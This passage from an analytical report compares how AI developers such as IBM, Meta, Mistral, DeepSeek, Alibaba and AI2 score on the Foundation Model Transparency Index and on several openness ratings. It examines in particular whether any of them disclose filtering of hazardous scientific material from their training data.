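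IBM's answer supports a stronger inference than any of the others. The methods point requires a complete list. If IBM's list is complete, as the scorers accepted, IBM had no separate step for hazardous science. The high score is then evidence that IBM did no hazard filtering, but only mild evidence, because the website list could contain sites with weapons instructions and the scorers could not check for a step that IBM left out.

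#### AI21 Labs

According to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, AI21 Labs prepares its data in five phases: selection, curation, filtering, augmentation and ingestion. Filtering involves unnamed outside organisations and includes "scanning for and removing toxic data". AI21 Labs earned the points for methods and purpose but not for techniques, because it didn't explain how it does the scanning.

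The notes for the purpose indicator give six sample purposes, including removing low-quality data, removing irrelevant data, removing toxic data and preparing the data for training. AI21 Labs' answer contains a version of all six. The company's pipeline may match the list, but "toxic data" is the Index's own phrase, and it is hard to know whether the company chose it to describe a particular filter or just repeated it from the notes. Either way, toxicity normally refers to abusive language, and nothing in the answer extends it to dangerous knowledge.

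#### DeepSeek

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the same passage from the company under all three processing indicators. In it, DeepSeek says it removes personal information and uses filters against hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible infringement. It also says it combines automatic and manual review to reduce statistical bias. The scorers found the general methods and purposes clear from this passage but did not award the point for techniques.

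This is the most explicit list of harmful content from any of the six, and every item on it belongs to harmful-content filtering. Violence is the item closest to weapons, but a filter for violent text would look for threats and gore, which a paper on how influenza spreads between ferrets doesn't contain.

The methods point also looks generous, because the criteria call for every method and the passage doesn't mention deleting duplicates, a routine step in preparing web text. The description is too general to support the inference that IBM's fuller list allows. If DeepSeek had run a hazard filter, there is no reason to expect this passage to mention it.

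#### Alibaba

Alibaba scored no points for data processing, but its answer contains the most interesting lead, a system that labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training data by educational value, field, domain and safety. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes the description of this system from the Qwen 3 technical report. Alibaba writes that the labels "support more effective data filtering and combination".

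A developer that labels its documents by both subject and safety has much of what it needs to filter out hazardous material. It could, for example, drop pages labelled as both microbiology and unsafe. But Alibaba doesn't define "safety" or say that it removed anything based on the labels. It says it used them to tune the proportions of the training mix by testing many blends on small models, which is quality control similar to AI2's for Olmo 3.

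Other parts of the same answer, however, suggest that the training data could include hazardous papers. Alibaba used a model to extract text from a large number of PDF-like documents, and together with a second clean-up step this produced trillions of tokens. Scientific papers usually circulate as PDFs. Alibaba also raised the share of science, technology, engineering and mathematics data in a later stage of pretraining. This doesn't prove that hazardous papers were included, but it gives a reader more reason to ask than anything in the answers that scored points.

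The scorers gave Alibaba the three zeros because it named no specific methods and didn't describe how it processed ordinary pretraining text. That is defensible under the criteria, but it is harder to see why DeepSeek's passage met the same standard. Two of DeepSeek's five points for data depend on that judgement, and without them its data score would equal Alibaba's.

#### Meta and Mistral

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists "Not disclosed" for all three processing indicators. Meta may have filtered Llama 4's data heavily or not at all. We can't infer which from the point Llama 2 earned for harmful data in 2023, because that point concerned a different model and training set.

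The Index scored a closed Mistral model, which got zero on this group of indicators, but Mistral's open-weight releases would probably have done about as badly. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral adds that it keeps the datasets proprietary for "both the Open-Source models and the Optimized models".

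### Where a hazard filter would appear

None of the three editions has an indicator that requires a developer to address hazard filtering. In 2023 and 2024, any description of a harmful-content filter was enough to earn the point, and in 2025 a description of ordinary data clean-up is enough.

A developer that filtered out hazards could still report it in 2025, most obviously in its answers about data processing. It could describe a step that removes documents on enhancing pathogens, the purpose of that step, and the classifier that carries it out. This would be valuable to readers, but it would earn three points, the same as IBM got for removing profanity and pages full of bullet points. Building such an expensive filter would therefore give a developer no advantage in the ranking over one that hadn't considered it.

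The 2025 indicators on risks and mitigations don't fill the gap. A developer earns one point for disclosing the risks it considered, which could include biological weapons. It earns others for disclosing its mitigations, showing which risk each one addresses, and reporting how well they work. But Wan and colleagues define these as post-training mitigations, such as teaching the model to refuse, so a developer can't earn the mitigation points by removing documents before pretraining.

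In an open-weight model, refusal training is easier to undo than data filtering, so the scoring favors the wrong safeguard. A developer could earn points for naming bioweapons as a risk, listing refusal training as the mitigation, and publishing test results for the refusals, even if it left virology papers in its training data.

Someone scoring an open-weight release can work around this without changing the Index's criteria. They can report the data points out of 20 and the processing points out of 3, and quote the sentence in which the developer names the content it removed. If there is no such sentence, or it mentions only toxicity, abuse or pornography, the entry for hazard filtering should be "not disclosed", whatever the other two numbers are.

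## Comparing scores from 2023, 2024 and 2025

The average score on the Index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40.69 in December 2025. The 17-point drop doesn't measure a decline in transparency, because by 2025 the team was asking mostly different questions of a different set of companies. Transparency may well have declined, as Stanford HAI's headline announcing the 2025 results said.

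| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 (Meta) | 85 (BigCode) | 95 (IBM) |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |

The 2024 leader was StarCoder, an open-weight model for writing computer code. It came from BigCode, a research collaboration supported by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, and the Index treated all three as one developer. StarCoder scored all 32 upstream points available that year. The 2025 edition does not include BigCode.

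### Figures that don't add up

The paper's abstract and a news item from Stanford University (2025) give the 2025 average as 40, while Bommasani and colleagues' Index website gives 41. The thirteen companies' scores add up to 529, for an average of 40.69, so the more precise figure in the body of the paper is right.

The same sum confirms Meta's 31 and Anthropic's 46, because the lower scores for them in one passage would reduce the average to 40.23. Meta's points by domain (7 upstream, 12 for the model and 12 downstream) also add up to 31.

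Another passage gives Meta's drop between 2024 and 2025 as 23 points. Its score fell by 29 points in that period, and by 23 between 2023 and 2025. Some of the group averages are also wrong. Wan and colleagues give an average of 82.5 for IBM and AI21 Labs and 25.3 for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, a ratio of more than 3. Averages calculated from the companies' total scores are 80.5 and 29.7, a ratio of 2.7. The paper's averages may be left over from an earlier draft. It is safer to recalculate a group average from the company totals than to quote the paper's figure.

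### The rise in 2024

The 2023 and 2024 scores are the easiest to compare because the team kept all 100 indicators and the standard for earning each point. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the eight developers in both editions all improved, by 19 points on average.

The questions stayed the same, but the evidence came from company reports instead of the team's own search. Three companies entered the same model both times, about seven months apart, and their scores give some idea of how much this change mattered. Meta's Llama 2 went from 54 to 60 and OpenAI's GPT-4 from 48 to 49. The Decoder's *AI companies make progress on AI transparency but sensitive issues remain shrouded* reports that AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 went from 25 to 75.

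The public did learn more as AI21 Labs' score rose. During the scoring process, the company published its first model card for Jurassic-2 (a short document describing a model and its limits). But its score of 75 reflects what it was willing to publish when a research team asked it 100 specific questions, and was a poor guide to what it would disclose about its next model.

Across all fourteen companies, newly released information accounted for 14.2 points of the 2024 average. Without it, the average would have been about 44, which is 7 points above the 2023 average. Some of that remaining rise probably comes from documents that the researchers missed in their 2023 search, and some from changes in which companies were scored.

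Another part of the increase came from companies reporting that they had no practice to describe. The average score on data labour, which covers the people who label and write training data, rose from 17 to 50 percent. But BigCode, Microsoft and Mistral earned their points by stating that they used no outside data workers. The other eleven companies averaged 36 percent.

One of the eight gains also comes from comparing two unrelated projects. Stanford CRFM (2024) credits Hugging Face with a 32-point improvement, which is the difference between BLOOMZ in 2023 and StarCoder in 2024. Different collaborations built the two models, from different data. StarCoder's score of 85 is therefore no evidence that anyone improved BLOOMZ's documentation.

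### The fall in 2025

The team changed most of the indicators between 2024 and 2025. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 list, 55 are new, 36 come from modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and only 9 are unchanged. Topics of the new indicators include the water used in training, protection for whistleblowers and the developer's largest government contracts. A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could therefore have received very different totals.

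The number of indicators in each domain also changed, rising from 32 to 34 for upstream, falling from 33 to 30 for model, and rising from 35 to 36 for downstream. IBM scored 34 upstream points in 2025, two more than the maximum possible in 2024.

Nearly two thirds of the drop in the overall average from 2024 to 2025 came from the change in which companies were scored. Adept, Aleph Alpha, BigCode, Microsoft and Stability AI, which averaged about 63 in 2024, dropped out. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added, with an average of 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell 6 points, from about 55 to 49.

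That 6-point fall understates the drop for most of the nine returning companies. Seven of them lost points, while IBM gained 31 and Writer gained 16. The median score for the nine fell from 55 to 41, though most of the questions were new.

Six companies appear in all three editions. Their average score was about 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so it was still higher than in the first edition. Their ranking almost reversed, with Meta and OpenAI scoring highest of the six in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

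All nine returning companies also entered a new flagship model, and three switched between closed and open weights. IBM and AI21 Labs moved from models available only through an online interface in 2024 to models with downloadable weights in 2025. Mistral went the other way, from the open-weight Mistral 7B to the closed Mistral Medium 3. Meta is the only company that entered an open-weight model in every edition.

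Fewer companies also wrote their own reports, which tends to lower scores. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies contacted agreed to write one (74 percent), compared with 7 of 23 in 2025 (30 percent). The percentages slightly exaggerate the change because the 2025 invitations included companies that the team hadn't contacted before. But participation also fell among the nine companies in both editions, from nine to seven, because Anthropic and Mistral no longer wrote their own reports.

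Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 reflects all of these changes, and the 18 is a score for a closed model. The 37-point difference therefore does not measure how much more secretive Mistral became.

DeepSeek and Alibaba have no earlier scores, so their scores of 32 and 26 can't show a trend. The two companies received the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. Of the other 12 points, DeepSeek earned nine and Alibaba earned three.

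### Where the points went

The totals by domain show which kinds of disclosure a company gained or lost, although the changed questions affect these figures too.

| | Upstream | Model | Downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points available | 32 → 34 | 33 → 30 | 35 → 36 | 100 → 100 |
| Meta | 15 → 7 | 25 → 12 | 20 → 12 | 60 → 31 |
| IBM | 22 → 34 | 22 → 28 | 20 → 33 | 64 → 95 |

Meta lost 8 points upstream, 13 in the model domain and 8 downstream, so 21 of the 29 points were lost outside the upstream domain, which includes training data. The model domain covers a model's abilities, its risks and the measures taken against them. In 2025 Meta earned one of the five points for risks and none of the five for safety measures built into the model. Three fewer points were available in that domain than in 2024, which accounts for little of the 13-point loss.

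Mistral's upstream score fell from 15 points to 0, and its combined score in the other two domains fell from 40 to 18. The upstream score of 0 means that Mistral disclosed no qualifying information about its data, computing power or training methods.

IBM gained in all three domains. About two fifths of its gain came from the upstream domain, where it already had a fairly strong score of 22 out of 32.

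### Questions that stayed the same

The nine unchanged indicators allow a stricter comparison, since a point on one of them means the same thing in every edition. Readers have to identify these indicators by their written criteria, not their names. Twelve indicators have the same name in the old and new lists, but only nine are unchanged, so at least three of the twelve must have new criteria. The Foundation Model Transparency Index repository on GitHub has the definitions, scores and company reports needed for this comparison.

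The stricter comparison shows, for example, that AI21 Labs gave the size of the training data for Jurassic-2 but not for Jamba 1.6. The company wrote its own report both times, so a poor search by the Index team can't explain the difference. Only Jamba 1.6 has downloadable weights, so AI21 Labs disclosed less about the size of its training data even as it made its model more open.

Comparing companies' disclosures instead of their scores extends the comparison beyond the nine indicators, because a developer that discloses nothing about a subject would fail under almost any wording of the question. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025.

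A developer's written answers can also become less detailed without changing its score. AI21 Labs once listed its training hardware as 768 Nvidia chips of one type and 2,048 Google chips of another. In 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60 to 40 between the two makers. Wan and colleagues consider the 2025 answer less precise, but the score stayed the same.

Meta's case is different because much of it depends on the technical report, which Meta published in detail for Llama 2 and not at all for Llama 4. The Llama 2 report set out three categories of content that the model should avoid: criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. For Llama 4, Meta published nothing similar and also stopped disclosing the training stages, the objective of each stage, and its instructions to people writing training data.

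A technical report would normally cover most of those subjects. A company that decides not to publish one can lose points on many indicators at once, so Meta's 29-point fall doesn't imply 29 separate decisions to withhold something. A company could also regain many of the points quickly by publishing a good report for a later model.

One of the losses that Wan and colleagues attribute to Meta is debatable. In 2024, Meta disclosed that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4, it named the newer H100 chip and reported 7.38 million total hours of chip time, but not the number of chips. This fails an indicator that requires both the type and amount of hardware. But the total hours are arguably more useful than the chip count for estimating how much computing went into the model.

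These examples show that some companies withdrew particular facts from public view, but they don't show how common this was, because Wan and colleagues chose them to illustrate backsliding. A fair count would cover all nine returning companies on the nine unchanged indicators, or 81 pairs of answers, including those that improved.

### Do open-weight developers disclose more?

The Index team has reported in every edition that open-weight developers score higher than closed ones. In 2023 all three open-weight developers finished in the top four. In 2024 the median open-weight developer scored 5.5 points more than the median closed one, although the group averages were less than two points apart. In 2025 the five open-weight developers averaged 50 and the eight closed developers about 35.

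| 2025 scores | Open-weight (5) | Closed (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 | 35 |
| Average without the group's top scorer | 39 | 30 |
| Median | 32 | 37 |

Without IBM, the open-weight average falls to about 39, only 4 points above the full closed group. Dropping the top scorer from both groups is fairer, and leaves the open-weight group about 9 points ahead. But the closed group has the higher median, and the team used medians for this comparison in 2024. With five companies in one group and eight in the other, the result depends heavily on the choice of statistic.

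Wan and colleagues add that in all three editions the top scorer had released its weights and the bottom scorer had not, but they are wrong about the bottom scorer in 2024. Adept came last that year, and its Fuyu-8B was an open-weight model. Adept scored 33 points in total and only one in the upstream domain, where open-weight developers are supposed to do best.

A bigger difficulty is that IBM and AI21 Labs, the two companies responsible for the open-weight lead in 2025, were in the closed group a year earlier. With closed models, IBM scored 64 and AI21 Labs 75, both above the 2024 average. AI21 Labs scored higher that year than it did in 2025 with an open-weight model. Both companies were willing to answer the team's questions before their flagship models were downloadable, so releasing the weights can't have caused that willingness. Meta entered an open-weight model every year and received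 its lowest score in 2025.

Part of open-weight developers' lead also comes automatically from releasing the weights. Developers get one point for publishing weights. Four other indicators cover basic facts about the model, such as its size and internal design, much of which anyone can see by inspecting the files. In 2025, open-weight developers averaged 3.2 of those four points, and closed developers averaged 0.5. Together with the point for publishing weights, that difference accounts for nearly 4 points of the 15-point gap.

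The clearest difference on training data is that four of the five open-weight developers disclosed its size in 2025, compared with only one of the eight closed developers, Writer. This is a small advantage for someone studying an open-weight model.

Closed developers did better in other areas in 2024, disclosing more about risks, safety measures and how they enforced their rules on use. Bommasani and colleagues note that open-weight developers often missed points for safety measures because they didn't state explicitly that they had applied none to the model, so some of that difference may come from leaving out that statement. Either way, a developer that lets people download its model may not be open about filtering.

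### Explanations for the decline

Developers have given the Index team several reasons for withholding information. In 2024 they mentioned legal exposure and trade secrets. Some did not have the information because a cloud provider or customer held it. Others had it but found it hard to release because they first had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives.

Copyright litigation is the most plausible explanation for secrecy about training data, because a developer that lists its sources may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Scores for giving outsiders access to the data fell from 20 percent in 2023 to 7 percent in 2024, while nearly everything else improved, and Bommasani and colleagues connect the drop to legal risk. But lawsuits over data don't explain why OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider, or why Meta lost 21 points outside the upstream domain.

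Competition is a more plausible explanation for why developers don't disclose their computing power. According to Wan and colleagues, the developers thought to use the most computing to train their models also disclose the least about it. Companies also cite competition as a reason for withholding much other information. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with the same standard sentence about protecting competitive advantage and intellectual property. Because that sentence is so general, it is weak evidence of why the company withheld any particular fact.

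Google gave more specific reasons. For training data, it cited the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material where a developer is likely to collect it. This is a reasonable objection to publishing a list of websites the developer will crawl again. It is a much weaker objection to describing the kinds of documents a filter removes, which is the information a reader interested in hazards needs.

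Wan and colleagues emphasize companies' own choices. All these companies work in the same industry, yet IBM earned every upstream point while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, so legal and commercial pressures evidently don't make disclosure impossible. But those pressures may differ between companies. IBM advertises its models by contrasting them with others trained on pirated data, and a company that is confident about its sources has less to lose by naming them.

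Customers may give developers a reason to choose transparency. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers in 2025, all sell mainly to other businesses. Amazon does too, but it scored only 39. The four companies averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer made it. Some developers told the team in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about transparency.

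Litigation and competition probably explain why data scores have been low in every edition. They explain the fall after 2024 less convincingly, because both pressures already existed when scores were rising. The two steepest falls have more direct causes. Meta released a model without a technical report, and Mistral's flagship became a closed commercial product. Wan and colleagues see such decisions as part of AI's move from a research field to a commercial market.

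### Is there a 2026 edition?

The Index team does not appear to have published a 2026 edition as of early December 2026. Wan and colleagues published their paper on the 2025 scores in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, so a citation to it with that date still refers to the 2025 scores.

Wan and colleagues expect companies to disclose more about their training data in the next edition, mainly because of new European rules. If the team keeps the 2025 indicators, readers will be able to compare companies' answers to the same 100 questions across editions for the first time since 2024. They will still need to check which model each company entered and who wrote its report.

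## Checking the score against other openness ratings

AI2 has no score on the Index, and BigScience has only one, from 2023, so the nearest substitute for both is an openness rating. These ratings cover universities and non-profits as well as companies. A company's openness rating can differ sharply from its Index score. IBM has the highest score ever recorded on the Index, but its Granite model ranks 71st of 123 in a European openness ranking.

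### The European Open Source AI Index

That ranking is the European Open Source AI Index (the European index), as it stood on 27 August 2026. It grew out of *Opening up ChatGPT*, a tracker by Andreas Liesenfeld, Mark Dingemanse and colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands. According to Radboud University's *Current resources*, a small team of academics and community members maintains the index.

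Nature's *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open* (2024) reported on an earlier round, in which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld assessed 40 language models whose makers described them as open. They graded 14 features of each model, giving 1 point for open, half a point for partly open and nothing for closed. AI2's OLMo 7B Instruct came first. *How Open Are Open Models?* lists 12 of the model's features as open and one as partly open, which makes 12.5 points out of 14.

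Two of the features concern training data, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning. The written criterion, on the European Open Source AI Index's *BLOOMZ* page, is whether the data sources are "comprehensively documented and made available".

In practice the raters accept less. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide on the index's website, names four things a developer might disclose: a list of sources, the exact proportions of the mix, the filtering method, or the full dataset. The raters accept any one of the four, so a developer could get credit for listing its sources even if it never mentions a filter. Blankvoort advises readers who need a particular kind of disclosure to check for it themselves.

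The raters give a short reason for each grade, usually with links, which makes checking easier. For Olmo 3.1 32B Think, the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page links to three pretraining datasets that anyone can download. Judging by their names, the largest holds 5.5 trillion tokens and the other two 100 billion each.

On the BLOOMZ page, the raters write that BigScience made the base model's data available and documented it in detail. But their link leads to the repository for BLOOMZ's fine-tuning, not to the text used to pretrain BLOOM.

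A model's overall rank can also mislead. AI2's Tülu is 33rd, more than fifty places above Llama 3.1, the Meta model that AI2 built it on. The two models share pretraining data, so AI2's good reputation for openness doesn't help anyone find out what Tülu learned before AI2 started working on it.

### The Artificial Analysis Openness Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched its own rating in December 2025. It uses the developer's public documents to give each model 0 to 3 points on each of six components. Two concern the weights (access and licence), two the training data (access and licence), and two the training method (how fully the developer describes it, and whether the developer released the code). The company converts the total, out of 18, to a score out of 100.

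Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Specification V1.0* sets out four levels of access to pretraining data:

- 0: the developer discloses nothing, or refers to its data only in general terms.
- 1: it gives details such as source types or dataset names, its filtering approach and the distribution of tokens.
- 2: it gives full details of all its sources and releases more than a trillion tokens of the data.
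- 3: it discloses all the data that someone with the training code would need to reproduce the final model.

Filtering appears only at level 1, and only as an example of the details that count. A developer can reach level 3 by publishing the finished dataset without explaining what it removed. This matters little to someone looking for a particular virology paper, because they can search the dataset itself.

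AI2's Olmo models score 89, which is 16 points out of 18. They get full marks for data access. They lose both points on the data licence because AI2 requires anyone who uses the data to credit it. The 89 measures openness, so it can't be compared with IBM's 95 on the Index, which measures transparency.

The total is a poor guide to other developers' data too, since data access accounts for only 3 of the 18 points. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a score of 67 for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2, which came with more than a trillion tokens of pretraining data. A model with full marks for its weights and training method but no disclosure about its data would also score 67. The data access grade alone is a better guide for this purpose.

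Even the published data grade has to be split into its pretraining and post-training scores, because the total uses their average. Mistral's Magistral Small 1.2 gets 0 for pretraining data and 1 for post-training data, so its half point comes entirely from post-training.

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* has a stricter rule for model updates than the Index applies in practice. Artificial Analysis counts only disclosures that are explicitly about the new release, unless the developer declares which parts haven't changed. IBM earned a point on the Index for Granite 3.3 by citing a paper about Granite 3.0. Artificial Analysis' rule would have required IBM to state first that the data was the same.

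### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published its pass-or-fail definition of open-source AI on 28 October 2024. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) explains that developers must release the complete source code for training and running the system, but need only describe the training data, in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The code must also show how the developer processed and filtered the data, according to a passage quoted in *IBM's Granite and contributions to LF AI & Data*, a thread on the Initiative's forum.

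Volunteers tested existing models against the definition in 2024. OLMo passed. BLOOM failed, but the volunteers thought it would probably pass if BigScience changed its licence, which forbids certain uses. Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

BLOOM's result is a useful warning for anyone scoring BigScience, because a model can fail this test despite good data documentation. The results are also old and were never meant as certificates. The Open Source Initiative calls the volunteers' checklist a learning tool and says it is not a manual for evaluating AI systems.

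### The Model Openness Framework

The Model Openness Framework, from a group within the Linux Foundation, sorts models into three classes. Le Hors (2026) gives the current requirements in *MOT*.

Class III, the easiest to reach, requires the model's weights and design, a technical report or research paper, test results, a model card and a data card (a short document describing the data). Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Only Class I requires the training datasets and the code that prepared them, which could show an outsider any filter the developer ran. Every component must also have an open licence.

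Developers usually grade themselves under this framework, so a class is closer to a developer's own claim than to an outside rating. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation group that hosts the framework, released an online tool in 2024 that produces what the group calls a "self-service score".

The forum thread about Granite describes Granite 4.0 as a Class III model, a class that requires a data card and a report or paper. Arnaud Le Hors, who presented the framework's requirements, works for IBM and co-chairs the group behind the framework. In April 2026, the European Open Source AI Index's raters wrote on its *Granite* page that they could find no datasheet for the model and that its paper was still forthcoming. IBM may have put the same information elsewhere, such as in the model card, but a buyer who relies on the class should ask to see the documents.

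### Five developers compared

The table shows what three sources recorded about pretraining data. The *Nature* column uses the tracker's marks for training data in general. The European column paraphrases the raters' written findings, including those on the European Open Source AI Index's pages for *Llama 4* and *Mistral Large 3*. A dash means the table has no grade for that developer, and doesn't imply a low one.

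| Developer | Nature | European Open Source AI Index | Artificial Analysis, data access (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | BLOOMZ, June 2024: open | BLOOMZ, August 2025: available and documented in detail | – |
| AI2 | OLMo, June 2024: open | Olmo 3.1 32B Think, April 2026: released and documented | Olmo 3.1 32B Think, December 2026: 3 |
| Meta | Llama 3 Instruct, June 2024: closed | Llama 4 Maverick, September 2025: general description of sources | Llama 3.3 70B, 2025: 1 |
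| Mistral | Mistral 7B-Instruct, June 2024: closed | Mistral Large 3, April 2026: no information | Magistral Small 1.2, 2025: 0 |
| IBM | – | Granite 4.0 H Small, April 2026: some datasets available, others internal | – |

The raters agree that AI2 is at the open end of the scale and Mistral at the closed end. Their agreement on Mistral is especially helpful because the Index scored a closed Mistral model in 2025, whereas all three Mistral models in the table have downloadable weights. Mistral disclosed nothing useful about the pretraining data of any of the three.

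### Why the raters disagree

IBM's score is the hardest to reconcile with other ratings. It earned all 20 points for data on the Index, and IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* reports that its overall score beat the next-best model's by 23 points. But the European raters found that its training data mixed available and internal datasets.

Both ratings can be right. The Index gives credit for describing data, and its replicability indicator exempts data that a developer produced itself, while the European raters look for what the public can get. The European raters also found no training code, datasheet or finished paper for Granite 4.0, so much of IBM's low rank has little to do with the contents of its training data. The two ratings also cover different versions of Granite.

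Meta's grades are harder to interpret. The June 2024 *Nature* article listed Llama 3 as closed on data, but Artificial Analysis gave Llama 3.3 a 1. The difference is partly due to the criteria, because Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for a description. It is probably also partly due to timing, since Meta didn't publish its long technical paper on the Llama 3 family until July 2024. Meta published no such paper for Llama 4, so Llama 3.3's score shouldn't be applied to it.

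Meta's published account of Llama 4's data is mostly a two-sentence description. It lists public data, licensed data and material from Meta's own products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta AI. The European raters quote this description as their finding on the base model. The Index's scorers gave it no point for public datasets because, according to Stanford CRFM, Meta didn't name any. On the Artificial Analysis scale, the description would probably score 0 or 1, depending on whether a rater considers Facebook and Instagram posts specific enough to count as a source.

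Before using a data grade, a reader needs to know what the rater would accept as evidence. A top grade from Artificial Analysis means the developer fully disclosed the data itself. Meeting the Open Source AI Definition might mean only that the developer described its data very well. A good mark on the European index could mean either, and a reader can tell which only from the raters' written reason.

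Licences cause a different sort of disagreement. BLOOM scores well on data in the European index but failed the Open Source Initiative's test because of its licence. Licence terms matter to a company building a product, but they have no bearing on whether the training data contained instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible.

### Changes since 2024

In April 2025 the European Open Source AI Index ranked OLMo 2 first and BLOOMZ second. By June, YuLan-Mini, a model from a Chinese university, ranked between them. In August 2026 the order was YuLan-Mini, the Swiss model Apertus, BLOOMZ and Olmo 3.

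AI2's drop from first to fourth doesn't mean it became more secretive about data, since the raters still record a full release of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, which replaced OLMo 2 as its entry. New competitors also joined the ranking. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the raters cut the list of features from 14 to 12 by dropping packaged software release and access through an online interface. BLOOMZ had no package and its interface was paused, so the change probably helped it against the others.

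BigScience ranks well because of work it did years ago. The project has finished, so BLOOMZ's grade can change only if the raters reassess it or revise their criteria.

Mistral's data grade was already so low that it could hardly fall. The tracker marked Mistral 7B-Instruct closed on training data in June 2024, and the European raters found no information about Mistral Large 3's data in April 2026. These openness ratings therefore show very little change on pretraining data, although Mistral's Index score fell steeply over roughly the same period.

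Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* is about a year old. When the index launched, OLMo led with a score of 89. In early December 2026, fourteen models had that score: eight from AI2, four from the Institute of Foundation Models and two from the Swiss AI Initiative. All fourteen got full marks for access to pretraining data but lost two points on the data's licence.

Nvidia came next, with 83 for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, up from the 67 that Nemotron Nano 9B v2 got at launch. The newer model scored as more open because of its training code and the more permissive licence for its weights, but its data grades are the same.

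### The charge of open-washing

Critics use "open-washing" to mean marketing a model as open source while withholding much of what that label implies. The label matters legally as well as for reputation, because the EU's AI Act treats open-source systems differently.

Meta introduced Llama 3.1 as "the next generation of our open source large language model", a phrase the European Open Source AI Index quotes in a comparison with BLOOMZ. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* objects that Meta's conditions significantly restrict reuse and that Meta provides no transparency about training data.

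The complaint about conditions is well supported. To inspect Llama 4's weights, a user has to accept Meta's own licence and, according to the European raters, provide a large amount of personal information. The complaint about data is slightly overstated, at least for Llama 3.3, but it fits Llama 4 better.

On the day Mistral released Mistral Large 3, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of treating "open-weight" and "open-source" as if they meant the same thing, and so drawing attention away from projects like Apertus that also provide their data. Mistral had recently signed an Open Source Initiative letter supporting open data as a European value, which makes its silence about its own data look worse.

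Anyone with the weights can run tests on a model, so Liesenfeld also goes too far in arguing that true performance evaluation is impossible without documented data. But without that documentation, they can't check whether the training data included the test questions, which would make a good result less impressive.

The case against Mistral is narrower than the one against Meta. Mistral Large 3 has an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets people use and modify the weights freely. The dispute is whether the licence is enough to make a model open source when nobody outside the company can see or rebuild the training data. Mistral calls its models open source, but under the Open Source Initiative's definition the licence isn't enough.

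Mistral's training data appears to have been closed from the start, since Mistral 7B's data was closed too. Open Future, by contrast, describes the company as starting out committed to openness and then becoming more closed.

### The case for withholding data

Mistral says it withholds its datasets because they are proprietary, and a company that spent heavily on choosing and cleaning its data could lose an advantage by giving it to competitors. Artificial Analysis accepts that competition and safety can both justify withholding information, and that some data may be suitable for training but not for disclosure, so it doesn't treat any particular score as ideal.

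Copyright provides another argument, because the law may let a developer train on a text without letting it republish that text. Even a developer that wants to share its dataset may therefore not be free to. Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026), in *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, list data sharing among the main challenges for open-source developers, along with the burden of complying with opt-outs and uncertainty over the EU's exceptions for text and data mining. An open licence on a dataset doesn't remove the problem. Blankvoort warns that many models are trained on openly licensed datasets that contain copyrighted material.

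Ai2 takes the opposite position, that real openness requires full access to data and code as well as weights. Its releases prove that a developer can work this way. But Ai2 is a non-profit research institute that doesn't depend on selling access to its models, so the competitive argument is much weaker in its case.

These are fairly good reasons for not publishing a dataset, but much weaker reasons for not describing one. Mistral could say which categories of text it filters out, and roughly how much it removed, without giving a competitor its data or republishing anybody's work. The Open Source Initiative's definition allows this by asking for information about the data instead of the data itself.

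Safety is the one argument against disclosure that might apply more strongly to a hazard filter than to the rest of the data. A list of every document that a developer removed for being useful to a bioweapons maker would show such a person exactly what to read, while a description of the topics covered would not.

### No criterion for hazard filtering

None of these four ratings has a criterion for removing hazardous material, or harmful content more broadly. Safety scorecards, by contrast, grade how companies manage risk.

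All four ratings mention filtering, but only as something to document. The European raters accept a filtering method as one of four kinds of disclosure, and Blankvoort considers it useful mainly for replication. Artificial Analysis mentions a "filtering approach" without specifying what the filter should remove. The Open Source AI Definition and Class I of the Model Openness Framework both call for code, which would reveal any hazard filter. A developer that only deleted spam and duplicates could satisfy all four criteria.

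AI2 could therefore earn its top data grade even with a training set full of virology papers, but the grade does mean that readers can check. They can download the Olmo datasets and search for the influenza paper's title or a distinctive sentence from it, which nobody outside Mistral can do for Mistral Large 3.

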